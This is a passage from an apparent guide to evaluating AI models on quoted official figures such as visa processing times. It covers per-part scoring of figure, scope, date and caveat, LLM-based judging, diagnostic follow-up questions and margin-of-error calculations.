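| Caveat | Premium processing may be available | The time depends on the office, so the assistant asks for the user's city | The official table was unreadable, so any figure is second-hand |

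On the third item, an assistant that gives no figure and explains why should pass, and the tester leaves the statistic and date unscored. An assistant that gives 6.5 months as if it had read the official table should fail on the caveat, even though the number is right.

A single total would hide these differences. Suppose one assistant answers the first question with "about 16 months", which passes only on the figure. Another replies, "According to USCIS data from October 2026, the published time at Service Center Operations for an H-1B visa issued abroad is 13 months." That answer gives the wrong figure but passes on statistic, scope and date, so it would have the higher total. The tester should therefore report the pass rate for each part and how often the figure and scope were both right.

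Even when an answer is wrong because its figure is old, it is reasonable to give some credit for correctly dating the figure, because a reader who sees "October" in December knows to look for an update.

A person can score a few dozen answers. For larger tests, a language model can do the scoring if the questions are specific enough. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses narrow questions, such as whether a summary presents a tentative claim as certain. A similar question for a delivery quote would be whether the answer presents an estimated date as firm. A person should still check a sample of the model's scores.

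When an assistant fails, two follow-ups help find the cause. The tester first pastes the official text into a new chat and repeats the question. If the assistant now gets the figure right, it had trouble finding or choosing the page. If it gets the figure right but leaves out the date, the tester asks, "What is the date of this data?" If it answers correctly, it had read the date but failed to report it, so a fixed answer format might help.

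The number of questions limits how much the results can show. If an assistant gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For an assistant that gets 80% right, the margin of error is 11 percentage points with 50 questions and 5.5 with 200. Asking about the same entry in ten different ways doesn't count as ten independent questions, because one failed download could make all ten answers wrong. A factory checking its own assistant needs to test only the few entries its plan depends on, and can repeat the test when the assistant gets a new model or the agency changes its page.
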